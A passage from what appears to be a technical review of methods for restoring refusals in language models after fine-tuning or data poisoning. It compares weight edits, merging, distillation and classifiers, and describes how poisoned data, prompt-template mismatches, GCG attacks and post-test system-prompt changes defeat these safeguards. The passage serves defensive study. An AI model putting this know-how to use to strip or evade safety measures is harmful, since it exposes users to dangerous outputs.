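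A third team, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), got weaker results with the one-example repair, which they used as a baseline for their own method in *SLDR*. They trained models to classify film reviews, using data in which a tenth of the examples were openly harmful, and had another model, Llama Guard 3, judge the replies to harmful requests. The repair cut the share of unsafe replies from 11.4% to 3.9% on Llama 3.1, and from 49.4% to 15.1% on Mistral. When the training data contained nothing harmful, the repair slightly raised Llama's share of unsafe replies, from 1.6% to 3.4%.

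These figures partly support the original claim. Between 3.4% and 4.7% of the repaired Llama model's replies were unsafe, whether harmful examples made up none of the training data or a fifth of it, so the result hardly depended on the amount of damage. But the unsafe rate never reached zero, and the repair reduced accuracy on at least one task, sorting news articles by topic, from 83% to 76%.

The *SLDR* team was promoting its own method, and a baseline that runs for so few updates could be sensitive to its settings. The two teams also used different test requests and judges. Still, the firm should retest its own model after a repair instead of assuming that one refusal has fixed it.

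#### Refusing too much

A model that refused everything would have an ASR of zero. The SQL scores rule out refusal on that scale, but they don't measure whether the model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Zhang and colleagues checked the task scores, MMLU and a test of general conversation, none of which is designed to detect this. In all their tests on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen, the repaired model answered fewer harmful requests than the original had, which is a reason to suspect that the repair makes models slightly more likely to refuse than they originally were.

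Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured this side effect in a related setting. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on three tasks in turn and added the same 500 examples to each task's data. Of these, 350 paired harmful requests with refusals, and 150 paired harmless requests with helpful answers to discourage needless refusals. The model's attack success rate (ASR) ended up 51.1 percentage points below the original model's on average, but its refusal rate on harmless questions that sound alarming ended up 53.4 points above the original's. Its task scores hardly changed.

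One refusal example should cause much less of this problem than 350 did, and the training in that experiment was also far longer. But the firm could easily miss the problem if it checked only ASR and the SQL score. Adding a few dozen harmless questions about passwords, deletion and access rights to its test would take little effort.

### Why one example can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain their result by looking at the safety gradient, the change in the weights that would most quickly make the chosen refusal more likely. For each weight matrix in the model, this gradient is also a matrix. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits it into separate directions and gives each direction a strength $\sigma_i$, its singular value. The cumulative energy ratio is the share of the total that belongs to the $k$ strongest directions out of $n$:

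$$\mathrm{CER}(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i^2}$$

In Llama 3.1, the 20 strongest directions held 92% of the energy, although matrices of this size can have thousands. If restoring refusals means moving the weights in only a few directions, a single example might well be enough to find them.

Some of this concentration is probably due to the example's short length. The gradient for a weight matrix is a sum with one term for each word or word fragment in the example, and each term can add at most one direction. The winning example has sixteen words plus some formatting, so its gradient couldn't have spread evenly over thousands of directions, whatever its topic. An equally short SQL example might have a similarly concentrated gradient.

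Comparing refusals with each other avoids part of this problem. The directions from the winning refusal overlapped heavily with those from the full set of safety examples, scoring 0.88 for Llama 3.1 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. One refusal therefore seems to change the weights in much the same way as hundreds would. However, the researchers give overlap scores only for the three general refusals, all of which worked. The refusal to write malware would be a better test, because it left an ASR of 16.4%. If it overlaps with the full set just as much, overlap can't be why the general refusals did better.

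The best evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers added the strongest safety directions directly to the weights of damaged models. Between 20 and 50 directions restored refusals to roughly their earlier level, so a few are enough, whatever the reason. When the change to the weights was too small, a damaged Llama 2 model still answered many harmful requests, and when it was too large, the model began to refuse harmless ones. This fits the account in which harmless fine-tuning leaves a refusal signal in place but lets a compliance signal outweigh it, since a modest change could then make the refusal signal the stronger one again.

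#### The convergence bound

The paper also contains a theorem about how fast the repair works. Let $L$ be the loss on the safety example, $L_0$ its value when the repair begins, and $L^\star$ the lowest value it can reach. The theorem says that gradient descent gets within $\varepsilon$ of $L^\star$ after a number of steps

$$t = O\left(r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log \frac{L_0 - L^\star}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

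The proof makes three assumptions:

- Near each step, a matrix $H$ bounds the curvature of the loss. Its largest eigenvalue is at most $\ell$, and its effective rank, the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the largest, is at most $r$.
- The loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla L\|^2 \geq \mu(L - L^\star)$, so the gradient can be small only when the loss is close to its minimum.
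- The step size $\eta$ is at most $1/(\ell r)$.

Under these assumptions, each step multiplies the remaining gap $L - L^\star$ by at most $1 - \mu\eta$. The number of model weights doesn't appear in the bound. Zhang and colleagues present this as a theoretical counterpart to their finding that repair is equally fast in small and large models, and they connect it to the small number of safety directions.

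The theorem is correct, but assuming a small number of directions only makes its bound looser. A gradient step changes the loss by at most $-\eta\|g\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 g^{\top} H g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $\eta$ is the step size. The proof bounds $g^{\top} H g$ by $\ell r\|g\|^2$, where $r$ is the number of directions. But the largest eigenvalue of $H$ is at most $\ell$, so $g^{\top} H g$ is at most $\ell\|g\|^2$. Using this instead gives the textbook bound, which has no $r$ and was already independent of the number of weights.

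It also leaves out the two things a defender would most like to know. The constants $\ell$ and $\mu$ could change with model size, in which case a larger model might need more steps after all. And $L$ measures only how well the model has learned one refusal, so a bound on this training loss can't explain the surprising result that learning the refusal made the model refuse 330 other requests.

### How far the result extends to larger models

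The argument that repair does not depend on size therefore relies on experiments. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 openly harmful examples each, then repaired them with a single refusal. All three repairs converged within 10 epochs, as did repairs of the 7-billion-parameter model after training on 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples.

This is reasonable evidence that the repair doesn't get drastically harder between 7 and 70 billion parameters in Llama 2. It falls well short of supporting the abstract's claim that recovery works regardless of model size. The three models come from one family, released in 2023, and Meta trained them in much the same way, so if something about that training makes refusals easy to restore, all three would share it. "Within 10 epochs" is also a coarse measure, because it doesn't distinguish a model that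 needed three epochs from one that needed nine.

The evidence also covers GPT-4.1, a newer commercial model. OpenAI hasn't published its size, so the result can't help show how repair varies with model size, but it makes it less likely that only small open models can be repaired with a few safety examples. Guo and colleagues say it is still an open question whether their own findings hold for the largest models.

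A more convincing test would take models of several sizes from two or three recent families, weaken each model's safety to the same ASR, and count the updates needed to restore its refusals. It should include models that reason at length before answering, because a refusal in the first few words may matter less for them.

### Who trains last

In all of these experiments, the defender trained the model last, after the damage was done. This includes the cases where Zhang and colleagues planted triggers or included a harmful answer to the same question they later used for the repair. They then tested the repaired model without any further training. They leave defences against adaptive adversaries, who would change their attack once they knew about the repair, to future work.

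For the firm with the SQL model, this order is realistic, since its employees can't retrain the model. But if the firm later wants to teach the model about a new set of tables, that training would come after the repair. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado cite an earlier experiment in which a model lost more of its safety when task training followed safety training than when it came first. In their own experiments, which covered every possible order of three tasks, the final ASR varied a good deal with the task that came last. The firm should therefore do the repair after all other training.

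### From cheap repair to cheap removal

If ten small updates can turn refusals back on, another ten might turn them off again, and a repaired model could become unsafe within minutes.

Restoring refusals with a few safety examples doesn't by itself show that the repair is easy to undo. The damaged and repaired models must be close together, since only a handful of updates separates them, but further training won't necessarily return the repaired model to its damaged state. The direction of training depends on the data, and different data might move the model elsewhere.

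The explanation for why a few safety examples can restore refusals gives the conclusion some support. Zhang and colleagues report that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the gradients from harmful data. If a small update along a few directions restores refusals, a small update in the opposite direction should weaken them.

The elasticity theory goes further and predicts that safety is easier to remove than to restore. According to *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024), language models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and the more deeply aligned a model is, the faster it returns when trained in reverse. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes this as an elastic force proportional to the size of each dataset. Pretraining uses vastly more data than safety training, so it should exert the stronger pull. On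 this theory, a more thorough repair wouldn't necessarily last longer. That agrees with an odd result from Guo and colleagues, whose Llama model with 256 extra safety examples ended up less safe after harmless fine-tuning than the model with none.

Qi and colleagues showed directly in 2023 that ten examples can remove the safeguards from a model fresh from the developer. It is still unclear how a repaired model compares with one that was never damaged. The closest evidence comes from *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which removal and repair both became less effective over five alternating rounds on Llama 3.1. This counts against the idea that safeguards can be removed and restored just as easily each time. But each of those repairs used hundreds of examples, so the result may not apply to a repair that uses only one.

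A simple, direct test would compare two copies of the same model with the same ASR, one that lost its refusals and had them repaired, and one that never lost them. Researchers would fine-tune both on the same harmless data, with several random seeds, and count how many harmful requests each answers afterwards. They could also repair the model with 1, 10 or 50 safety examples to see whether using more makes the repair last longer. For deliberate removal, they would measure how much effort it takes to reach a given ASR in each copy.

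The firm has more reason to want this experiment than a hostile holder of the weights does, because the firm will probably fine-tune its repaired model again the next time its database changes. A hostile holder doesn't need to reverse the repair, since they can keep a copy of the model from before it.

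## Restoring refusals by editing weights or adding a separate classifier

The firm could also repair its SQL model without training it on refusals. It has the weights of the original model, $\theta_0$, and those of the fine-tuned one, $\theta^*$. Everything that fine-tuning did to the model is in the difference between them:

$$\Delta = \theta^* - \theta_0$$

Part of $\Delta$ encodes the SQL skill, and part of it damages refusals. If the firm could tell these parts apart, it could cancel the damage by arithmetic and keep the skill. Most repairs that avoid retraining try to do roughly this, and they differ mainly in how they estimate where the damage is. One recent method instead leaves the weights unchanged and adds a small, separate classifier to catch harmful requests.

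### Adding a safety vector

Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced an early repair of this kind, called RESTA. They made an unsafe version of the original model and subtracted its weights from the original's. The result is a safety vector, and the repair adds a scaled copy of it to the fine-tuned weights:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_0 - \theta_{\text{unsafe}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta^* + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

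The idea is that fine-tuning moves a model towards its new task but also, as a side effect, some distance backwards along the safety vector. In a toy model with only two weights, suppose the original weights are (2.0, 1.0) and the unsafe version's are (1.6, 1.2), so the safety vector is (0.4, −0.2). Ideally, fine-tuning would move the weights to (2.1, 1.4), but the side effect subtracts half the safety vector and leaves them at (1.9, 1.5). Adding back that half, (0.2, −0.1), gives (2.1, 1.4), which has the new skill without the loss of safety.

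The toy example works because $\gamma$ exactly matches the distance the model slid back. Nobody knows that distance for a real model, so Bhardwaj and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout.

The method also assumes that the damage lies along the safety vector. The drift that Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B did not run opposite to the change made by safety training, so computing the vector from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, as RESTA does, is probably better than computing it from the model before safety training.

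Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five harmless datasets, covering instructions in three languages, plus code and mathematics. They tested the models on three existing sets of harmful questions. RESTA reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training, and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full-parameter training. The original model's share was about 1.5%, so RESTA restored the original level only after full-parameter training. RESTA also lowered task scores by an average of 2.41% of their value after LoRA and 0.47% after full-parameter training, less than a point in both cases.

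The repair was weaker in other languages. On harmful questions in Vietnamese, the LoRA-trained models still gave unsafe replies 27.4% of the time after the repair, down from 53.6%. The original model's rate was 10.2%.

To use RESTA, the firm would need the original weights and an unsafe version of the same model, which it may be uncomfortable keeping on its servers. It would need to make the safety vector only once, since the same vector works for different models fine-tuned from the same original. *LSSF* (2026), a later variant, extracts the vector's main directions and adds only those.

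### Going part of the way back

Merging needs no safety vector. The firm would average the original and fine-tuned weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_0 + \lambda\,\theta^* = \theta_0 + \lambda\Delta$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the toy model ends up at (1.95, 1.25). Merging has halved both the damage and the useful change, but in practice, halving the useful change often doesn't reduce the new skill.

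Farn, Su and colleagues tested this on three models and four tasks in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024). Their best result came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct after LoRA training on doctor-patient conversations. Merging reduced its ASR from 30.06% to 0.32% on AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and from 38.85% to 4.06% on the 330 requests written by Qi and colleagues. The similarity between its answers and the doctors' rose slightly, from 0.571 to 0.574. Merging also restored much of the model's lost ability to follow detailed instructions.

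Qwen2.5-7B recovered less. After training on reasoning problems, it answered 17.88% of the 330 requests. Merging reduced this to 12.32%, still above the original model's 9.09%. After training to use software tools, merging raised the rate from 8.08% to 9.39%.

These results may be uneven because the researchers chose the $\lambda$ with the best task score, without selecting for safety. With two more elaborate merging methods, the medical Llama model answered more than 23% of the 330 requests, though a smaller $\lambda$ might have reduced that share. The firm could avoid this problem by testing several values on both SQL and harmful requests. Such testing is harder for a fine-tuning service with many customers, and *TRACE* (2026) finds that merging methods trade safety against usefulness in that setting.

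Farn and colleagues tested only harmless training data and plainly worded harmful requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes both their work and RESTA, describing them as tested with fixed prompts on a narrow range of models or skills.

#### Choosing which weights to return

Averaging treats every weight alike. A more selective repair returns some weights fully to their original values and leaves the others as they are:

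$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta^* - m \odot \Delta$$

Here $m$ has a 1 for each weight to return and a 0 for each weight to leave unchanged, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) uses gradients to pick a limited set of weights whose return should restore refusals, and undoes part of the return if it harms performance on the task. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges whole layers that have become unsafe with the same layers of a separately trained safe model. Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* that neither RESTA nor partial return is reliable against poisoned data when the defender doesn't know the attacker's prompt template.

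Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, copy selected neurons into the fine-tuned model from a donor model that is safer than the original. They create the donor from two versions of one model at different stages of safety training, by extending the weight changes between them past the safer version. For example, if a weight rose from 1.0 to 1.2 between the two stages, the donor's weight is $1.2 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 1.38$. They then compare the fifth of the donor's neurons that matter most for safety with the same neurons in the fine-tuned model. If a layer's neurons have changed a lot, the method is likely to replace them with the donor's.

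Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to classify film reviews, using data in which between 1% and 30% of the examples were harmful. On average, the transplant cut the share of unsafe replies from 61.1% to 22.8%, while accuracy went from 94.8% to 95.1%. With 5% harmful data, replacing the selected neurons reduced unsafe replies from 56.6% to 20.4%, while replacing randomly chosen ones reduced them only to 46.1%.

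A model that gives unsafe replies to a fifth of harmful requests is still unsafe. The result also depended on the original safety training. When that training had used example answers without pairs of better and worse ones, the transplant reduced unsafe replies only from 53.3% to 46.6%. Mistral's incomplete recovery after the one-example repair suggests that this repair, too, was limited by the original safety training.

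The firm would probably find this method hard to use. A developer has versions of its model from several stages of safety training, but a company that downloads a finished chat model has only the last one and would have to train the other version the method needs.

### Removing noise from the update

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) decide what to remove from $\Delta$ without considering refusals. They argue that the useful part of $\Delta$ is concentrated in a few strong directions, while training in small batches leaves random changes spread thinly over all the others. Ordinary training doesn't remove this noise if it doesn't harm the task, but the noise may harm the model's other abilities.

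Their method splits the update to each weight matrix into directions, each with a singular value for its strength, and deletes the weak ones. Random-matrix theory supplies the threshold. In an $n \times n$ matrix of pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest singular value is about $2\sigma\sqrt{n}$. The best place to cut is slightly higher, at

$$\tau = \frac{4}{\sqrt{3}}\,\sigma\sqrt{n} \approx 2.86 \times \text{the median singular value}$$

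The threshold can be based on the median singular value because most of the directions are noise. If the singular values were 9, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the median would be 1 and the threshold 2.86, so the repair would keep the first two directions and delete the rest. The repair requires only the original and fine-tuned weights and has no settings to tune.

Abro and Tahir applied it to Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct after full-parameter training on seven tasks. The repaired models kept 97.3% of their accuracy on the new task and recovered, on average, 80.9% of what they had lost on other tests. Plain merging gave similar results, 97.5% and 76.3%, but kept 55.8% of what the models had gained on tests outside their new task, compared with 73.1% for the repaired models.

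For safety, the results were mixed. This table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused, so higher is safer.

| Model and new task | Original | Fine-tuned | Noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, pronoun puzzles | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen, encyclopedia questions | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen, medical questions | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% |
| Llama, pronoun puzzles | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
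| Llama, encyclopedia questions | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Llama, medical questions | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

In the four cases where fine-tuning had weakened refusals, removing the noise recovered more than half of the loss. But Qwen had become more likely to refuse after medical training, and the repair left it less likely to refuse than the original model. The method seems to move a model back towards its original behaviour, whether fine-tuning made it refuse more or less. This can also help when training makes a model refuse too often. Qwen wrongly refused 2.8% of harmless requests that sound dangerous before training on encyclopedia questions, 15.6% after training, and 4.0% after the repair.

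The method probably fails in two cases. The first is LoRA fine-tuning, which restricts each update to a small number of directions, often 16 or fewer, so almost all of the update's singular values are zero. The median is then also zero, and the repair deletes practically nothing. The second is fine-tuning on harmful data, which Abro and Tahir didn't test. If a dataset teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, that compliance would probably be among the strong directions that the method keeps.

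### Strengthening the refusal signal

If a refusal signal survives fine-tuning but a compliance signal outweighs it, another option is to turn the refusal signal up. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, do this with a method called SPECTRA. They average the original model's internal states over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract. The difference is the refusal direction $r$, and pushing the model's state along it makes a refusal more likely. They then write this direction into weight matrices $W$ in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

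$$W' = W + \alpha\, r r^{\top} \Pi W$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful prompts. If the output was $h$ before the edit, afterwards it is

$$h' = h + \alpha\,(r^{\top} \Pi h)\, r$$

The term in brackets measures how much refusal signal the state already contains. If it is 4 for a request for malware and 0.2 for a question about sales figures, an edit with $\alpha = 0.5$ pushes the first state towards refusal by 2 and the second by 0.1. The edit therefore amplifies an existing signal and should have little effect on harmless requests.

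Chhabra and colleagues also found that in a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on medical data, the chosen layer wrote about a quarter less along the refusal direction than in the original. Almost none of this loss came from changes to the layer's own weights, so earlier layers must have been passing on a weaker signal. The edit compensates for this without repairing those earlier layers.

They tested five publicly available models that other groups had fine-tuned for medicine, law or finance. The table shows ASR on harmful requests from each model's own field and ASR under GCG, an automated attack that searches for text to defeat a model's refusals.

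| Model | Field | ASR in the field | ASR under GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 71.83% → 7.04% | 66% → 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 20.00% → 5.44% | 36% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 28.78% → 11.56% | 31% → 6% |
| Llama 2 7B | Law | 17.00% → 6.50% | 66% → 43% |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 8.45% → 7.05% | 62% → 47% |

Gemma improved from answering about 102 of the 142 requests in the finance test to answering 10, while Llama went from 12 to 10, which could easily be chance. The gains in medicine and law are encouraging because the method used no safety data from any of these fields. But the GCG results for the law and finance versions of Llama show that a determined user could still get past the refusals quite often.

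The edit left medical knowledge scores unchanged and raised or lowered law and finance scores by a few points. The finance version of Gemma, whose safety improved the most, lost 5 points on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions.

On 1,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions, needless refusals rose by at most 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 15 points for SafeMERGE. This is a fairly easy test because few Alpaca instructions sound dangerous. A finance model could pass it and still refuse an accountant's question about how money laundering works.

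The repair requires the original weights and lists of harmful and harmless prompts, but no written refusals. Each model needed its own values for $\alpha$ and for the size of the subspace that $\Pi$ keeps, so the firm would have to find them by experiment.

### Putting a classifier beside the model

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and attaches a small side network. This network reads the model's internal states while the model processes a prompt, then scores the prompt from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). If the score is above 0.5, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the fine-tuned model answers as usual. In models of seven or eight billion parameters, the side network adds 3–4% to the number of weights.

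Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be a lot of work, so another network, called a hypernetwork, generates it. The researchers prepared the hypernetwork by fine-tuning a base model on 18 datasets and training a side network for each of the resulting models. They then ran a set of calibration prompts through each model and averaged its internal state at every layer:

$$a_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_\ell(x_i)$$

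Here $h_\ell(x_i)$ is the state at layer $\ell$ after prompt $x_i$. The averages form a fingerprint of how fine-tuning changed the model. The hypernetwork learned to turn each fingerprint into the weights of a suitable side network. For a new fine-tuned model, it needs 50 calibration prompts and a single pass, with no further training.

The researchers tested this on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, each fine-tuned on 12 datasets that the hypernetwork had not seen. Before the repair, the models gave harmful replies to between 19% and 31% of harmful requests on average, depending on the model and the test set. With the side network, the highest rate for any fine-tuned model was 0.7%. The original models' rates ranged from 0.2% to 4.7%, so in some cases the repaired models gave fewer harmful replies than the originals.

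With the side network, average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% for Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% for Qwen. The one-example repair, which the same team ran for comparison, reduced Llama's average to 54.0%. Llama's losses with the side network were larger on two tasks, at 3.5 points on sorting news articles by topic and 3.4 points on Dolly's general instructions. Since the model itself hadn't changed, the side network must have blocked harmless prompts, including nearly 4% of the news articles. News often covers wars and crimes, so this is not very surprising, but a company that handles such material would need to check for it.

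Aliev and colleagues also compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, Meta's general-purpose safety classifier, which has 12 billion parameters. They report that Llama Guard missed 53.6% of the harmful requests in BeaverTails, one of their three test sets, compared with 0.1% for HyperSafe. These figures can't be measuring the same thing, because even the worst of the fine-tuned Llama models, with no protection, gave harmful replies to only 41.7% of those requests. The figure for Llama Guard seems to count every request it failed to flag, including those the model would have refused anyway, while the figure for HyperSafe counts harmful replies. HyperSafe may well be better, but the comparison exaggerates its advantage.

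A side network also leaves the model's own refusals as weak as they were before the repair, and a harmful request reaches that model if a user disguises it well enough to get a low score. The researchers tested the side network on three fixed sets of harmful requests but not on attacks designed to fool it. Chhabra and colleagues did run attacks designed to defeat their repair, so for now there is better evidence about how it holds up against a determined user.

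HyperSafe makes the most sense for an organisation that fine-tunes the same base model many times. The firm with one SQL model would have to fine-tune 18 others first, unless somebody had already published a suitable hypernetwork.

### Keeping the repair in place

The methods also differ in how easily someone can separate the repair from the model afterwards.

| Repair | Needed besides the fine-tuned weights | What changes | How to separate it afterwards |
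|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector (RESTA) | Original model and an unsafe version of it | Weights throughout the model | Subtract the scaled vector |
| Merging | Original model | Every weight that fine-tuning changed | Work back from the original and $\lambda$ |
| Neuron transplant (NLSR) | Two stages of safety training | Selected neurons | Only with a saved copy of the old values |
| Noise removal | Original model | The weak part of each update | Only with a saved copy of what was deleted |
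| Refusal direction (SPECTRA) | Original model and two lists of prompts | Matrices in one layer | Subtract the added term |
| Side network (HyperSafe) | A trained hypernetwork and 50 prompts | Nothing in the model | Stop running it |

The firm benefits when a repair is easy to remove. If the repair makes the SQL model refuse sensible questions, the firm can remove it and try a different strength. When the database changes and the firm fine-tunes again from the original model, it can add the same safety vector to the new weights. A weight edit is also copied along with the model to another server, while a side network must be installed there separately.

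A separate classifier protects people only while someone runs it, and a weight edit only while someone uses the edited copy. A fine-tuning service can ensure that either repair stays in place because it holds the weights and serves the model. Someone who has downloaded the model can turn off the classifier or keep using the unedited copy, so the last column of the table hardly matters for anyone who doesn't want the repair.

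## Repairing a model after its training data were poisoned

Suppose the firm bought its SQL examples from a supplier, and somebody had added harmful requests, paired with answers that comply, to the file. The firm still trains the model last, so it can use every repair that works after an accident. The same is true of a company that downloads an untrusted model or adapter (a small file of LoRA matrices that gives a base model a new skill).

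A firm knows less about the damage after poisoning than after an accident. After an accident, it knows its own data and training settings, and nobody has arranged the damage to escape its tests. After poisoning, an outsider has chosen the subjects on which the model misbehaves, the prompt template, and possibly a trigger. The prompt template is the fixed text and formatting around a user's message, including the system prompt. The firm might repair the model using its own template, get a good score, and never test the template that causes the misbehavior.

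### When attacker and defender use different templates

In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues poisoned Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it by mixing 1,500 harmful examples into the training data for a useful task such as SQL. The attacker used a minimal template, the model's native chat template, or one of their own design. The defender didn't know which, and repaired the model using either the minimal or the native template. Another language model then judged the replies to 700 harmful requests.

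The poisoned models performed well enough at their task to satisfy a buyer. The share of SQL commands that Llama got exactly right rose from zero to about 60%. But all three models now answered between 60% and 65% of the harmful requests.

The researchers compared four existing repairs with one of their own. RESTA adds a safety vector to the weights, and partial return restores selected weights to their original values. Soft-SFT trains the model on refusals, with a weighting meant to make the refusal hold beyond the first few words of a reply. SSRD pushes the model's internal states towards safe ones. The table gives the ASR for Llama 2. Each test used the same template as the repair.

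| Repair | Attack native, repair native | Attack native, repair minimal | Attack minimal, repair minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never attacked | 1.7% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| Two-teacher distillation (new) | 2.4% | 28.3% | 20.1% |
| SSRD | 3.1% | 46.3% | 28.4% |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3% | 49.9% | 50.1% |
| RESTA | 6.3% | 53.1% | 21.9% |
| Partial return | 30.9% | 28.9% | 37.7% |

The contrast is most striking for RESTA, after which the ASR was 6.3% when attacker and defender both used the native template but 53.1% when the defender used the minimal one. Part of this 47-point gap comes from the test template, which changed along with the repair template. Even the untouched Llama 2 is much less safe in the minimal template. The last column allows a fairer comparison. With the minimal template for both repair and test, RESTA reached 21.9% if the attacker had used that template too and 53.1%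 if not. The mismatch itself therefore raised the ASR by about 31 points.

In the same comparison, RESTA lost 40 points on Qwen and 33 on Gemma. Soft-SFT hardly changed on any of the three models, and partial return did somewhat better with a mismatch than without one. So the template problem is severe for RESTA and serious for SSRD on two of the models, but it does not affect every repair method. The explanation from Guo, Ma and colleagues fits RESTA best. A safety vector comes from comparing a safe model with an unsafe one, so a defender who makes that comparison in one template gets a direction that suits that template.

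The firm would at least notice this particular failure, because Llama also got only 3.6% of its SQL commands right after the mismatched repair.

Knowing the attacker's template didn't always help. When the researchers let the defender use it, Llama still answered 62.1% of harmful requests after RESTA and 87.0% after partial return, compared with 65.0% without any repair.

### Learning from two teachers

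The new method is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's probabilities for the next word. The model under repair starts as a copy of the poisoned model $\theta^*$ and has two teachers. On harmful requests it copies the original model $\theta_0$, which refuses them. On task examples it copies the poisoned model, which knows SQL:

$$q_t = \begin{cases} \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a harmful request} \\ \pi_{\theta^*}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is a task example} \end{cases}$$

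Here $q_t$ holds the teacher's probability for each possible word at position $t$, given the text $x_{<t}$ before it. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and those of the model under repair, with one simplification. It keeps the teacher's $K$ most likely words separate and lumps all other words together:

$$\ell_t = \sum_{j=1}^{K+1} Q_j \ln \frac{Q_j}{P_j}$$

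$Q_1$ to $Q_K$ are the teacher's probabilities for those words, $Q_{K+1}$ is its total probability for all other words, and each $P_j$ is the corresponding probability from the model under repair. Training minimises the average of $\ell_t$ over all positions and examples. The main experiments use $K = 50$.

Take $K = 2$ and a harmful request. Say the original model begins its reply with "Sorry" 90% of the time, "Sure" 5% and anything else 5%, while the poisoned model's figures are 20%, 70% and 10%. The loss is then

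$$0.9 \ln \tfrac{0.9}{0.2} + 0.05 \ln \tfrac{0.05}{0.7} + 0.05 \ln \tfrac{0.05}{0.1} \approx 1.19$$

and it falls to zero as the model learns to begin like the original. On an SQL question the loss starts at zero, since the model is still identical to its teacher, so training disturbs the SQL skill only a little. Zhang, He and colleagues used nearly the same two comparisons to choose their single refusal. The distillation method trains on them directly.

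When Guo, Ma and colleagues repaired and tested Llama in its native template, it answered 2.1% to 2.4% of harmful requests, whichever template the attacker had used. Its SQL score stayed at about 60%. Gemma answered 5.1% to 5.6% of harmful requests, compared with 2.4% for the untouched model, and Qwen answered 6.6% to 11.1%, compared with 9.3%. The repair took about 16 minutes on Gemma, while partial return took almost two hours.

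This method also depends on the template, more than the table suggests. In a separate experiment, the attack and the test both used Llama's native template and only the repair template varied. With 1,500 repair examples, the ASR was 2.4% after a repair in the native template and 35.6% after one in the minimal template. With 6,500 examples, the ASR after a repair in the minimal template was still 26.0%. The native template is evidently the better choice for a defender against these three attacks, but another attacker might design a template against which it works less well.

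The defender in these experiments also knew more than a real one would. The attack, the repair and the test all drew their harmful requests from one public collection, BeaverTails, so the defender did not have to guess what kind of examples to use. Because the repaired model copies the poisoned one on SQL questions, the method would preserve any bad SQL behavior learned from the poisoned data, such as writing commands that delete tables.

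The researchers also tried replacing the poisoned teacher with a model trained only on clean SQL data. The repaired Llama got 69.2% of its commands right instead of 60.7%, and the attack success rate was similar. But a defender with that much clean data could fine-tune the original model on it and discard the poisoned one.

### Changing the system prompt after the repair

Guo, Ma and colleagues attacked and repaired the Llama models in the native template, then switched them to the minimal one. This imitates a user who rewrites the system prompt after a model has passed its test. A customer with API access can often do that, though the firm's employees may not be able to.

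| Repair | ASR, native template | ASR, minimal template | Minimal template, compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never attacked | 1.7% | 18.6% | |
| Two-teacher distillation | 2.4% | 19.7% | +1.1 points |
| SSRD | 3.1% | 22.3% | +3.7 points |
| RESTA | 6.3% | 24.1% | +5.5 points |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3% | 36.4% | +17.8 points |
| Partial return | 30.9% | 42.3% | +23.7 points |

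The researchers conclude that current repairs hold only under particular prompts, and that this is an intrinsic limit of the approach. That may be too strong, because Llama 2 already answered 18.6% of these requests in the minimal template before anybody attacked it. The model repaired by distillation from the original rose from 2.4% to 19.7%, which is only about eight requests out of 700 above the original's rate, a difference that could easily be chance. Distillation restored the original model's weakness along with its refusals. With soft-SFT and partial return, that weakness explains only about half of the ASR or less, and the rest is damage that the repair didn't undo.

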